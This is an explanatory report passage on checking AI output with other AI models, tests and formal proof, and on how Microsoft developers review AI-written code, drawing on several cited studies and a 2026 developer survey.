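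Researchers who use AI to check AI try to guard against shared errors. Choudhuri and colleagues used models from three companies to analyse their survey of Microsoft developers, since models from one family can agree simply because they share an error. One of the researchers also classified 50 of the answers without seeing the models' classifications, and the two sets agreed closely. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their 2026 analysis, but they warn that even different families may make similar mistakes. People can share errors with AI too. In Xu and colleagues' study, many of the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong were also hard for the participants.

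Agreement between checkers can give people false confidence. In the trivia tournament, when one AI agent repeated a team's wrong answer and another gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When two models agree, a reviewer should ask whether both could have made the same mistake.

Formal proof, such as a proof checked in Lean, gives the strongest guarantee, but only for work that people can state in exact terms.

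| Machine check | What it can catch | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Results that differ from the expected ones | What to expect, and which situations to test |
| A second model | Errors that the two models do not share | Disagreements, and whether both models could be wrong |
| Formal proof | Any step that does not follow | Whether the formal statement is what they meant to prove |

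### Reviewing AI-written code at Microsoft

Software developers use all these checks, and many now spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing AI. In the August 2026 survey of developers at Microsoft, which also builds AI systems, 89% said that AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit". Choudhuri and colleagues conclude from the developers' accounts that AI can supply skills faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and that developers have to supply the judgment it lacks.

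Some of the developers do part of this before the AI writes anything, by putting their own judgement into specifications, standards and success criteria for it to follow. This could reduce errors before the code reaches a reviewer, and it gives the reviewer a written standard to compare the code with. It relies on developers knowing enough to write a good standard.

Reading the code still takes a lot of time. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study in which checking AI suggestions took up more of programmers' sessions than any other activity. In another they cite, teams sped up after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, but their code also became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic analysis, which contributed to a later slowdown. Developers may also misjudge what they gain. In a third study, experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI but believed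 it had made them faster.

The Microsoft survey did not measure how many errors developers caught in AI-written code or how much good code they rejected. Both numbers are needed to tell whether their reviews reduce errors.
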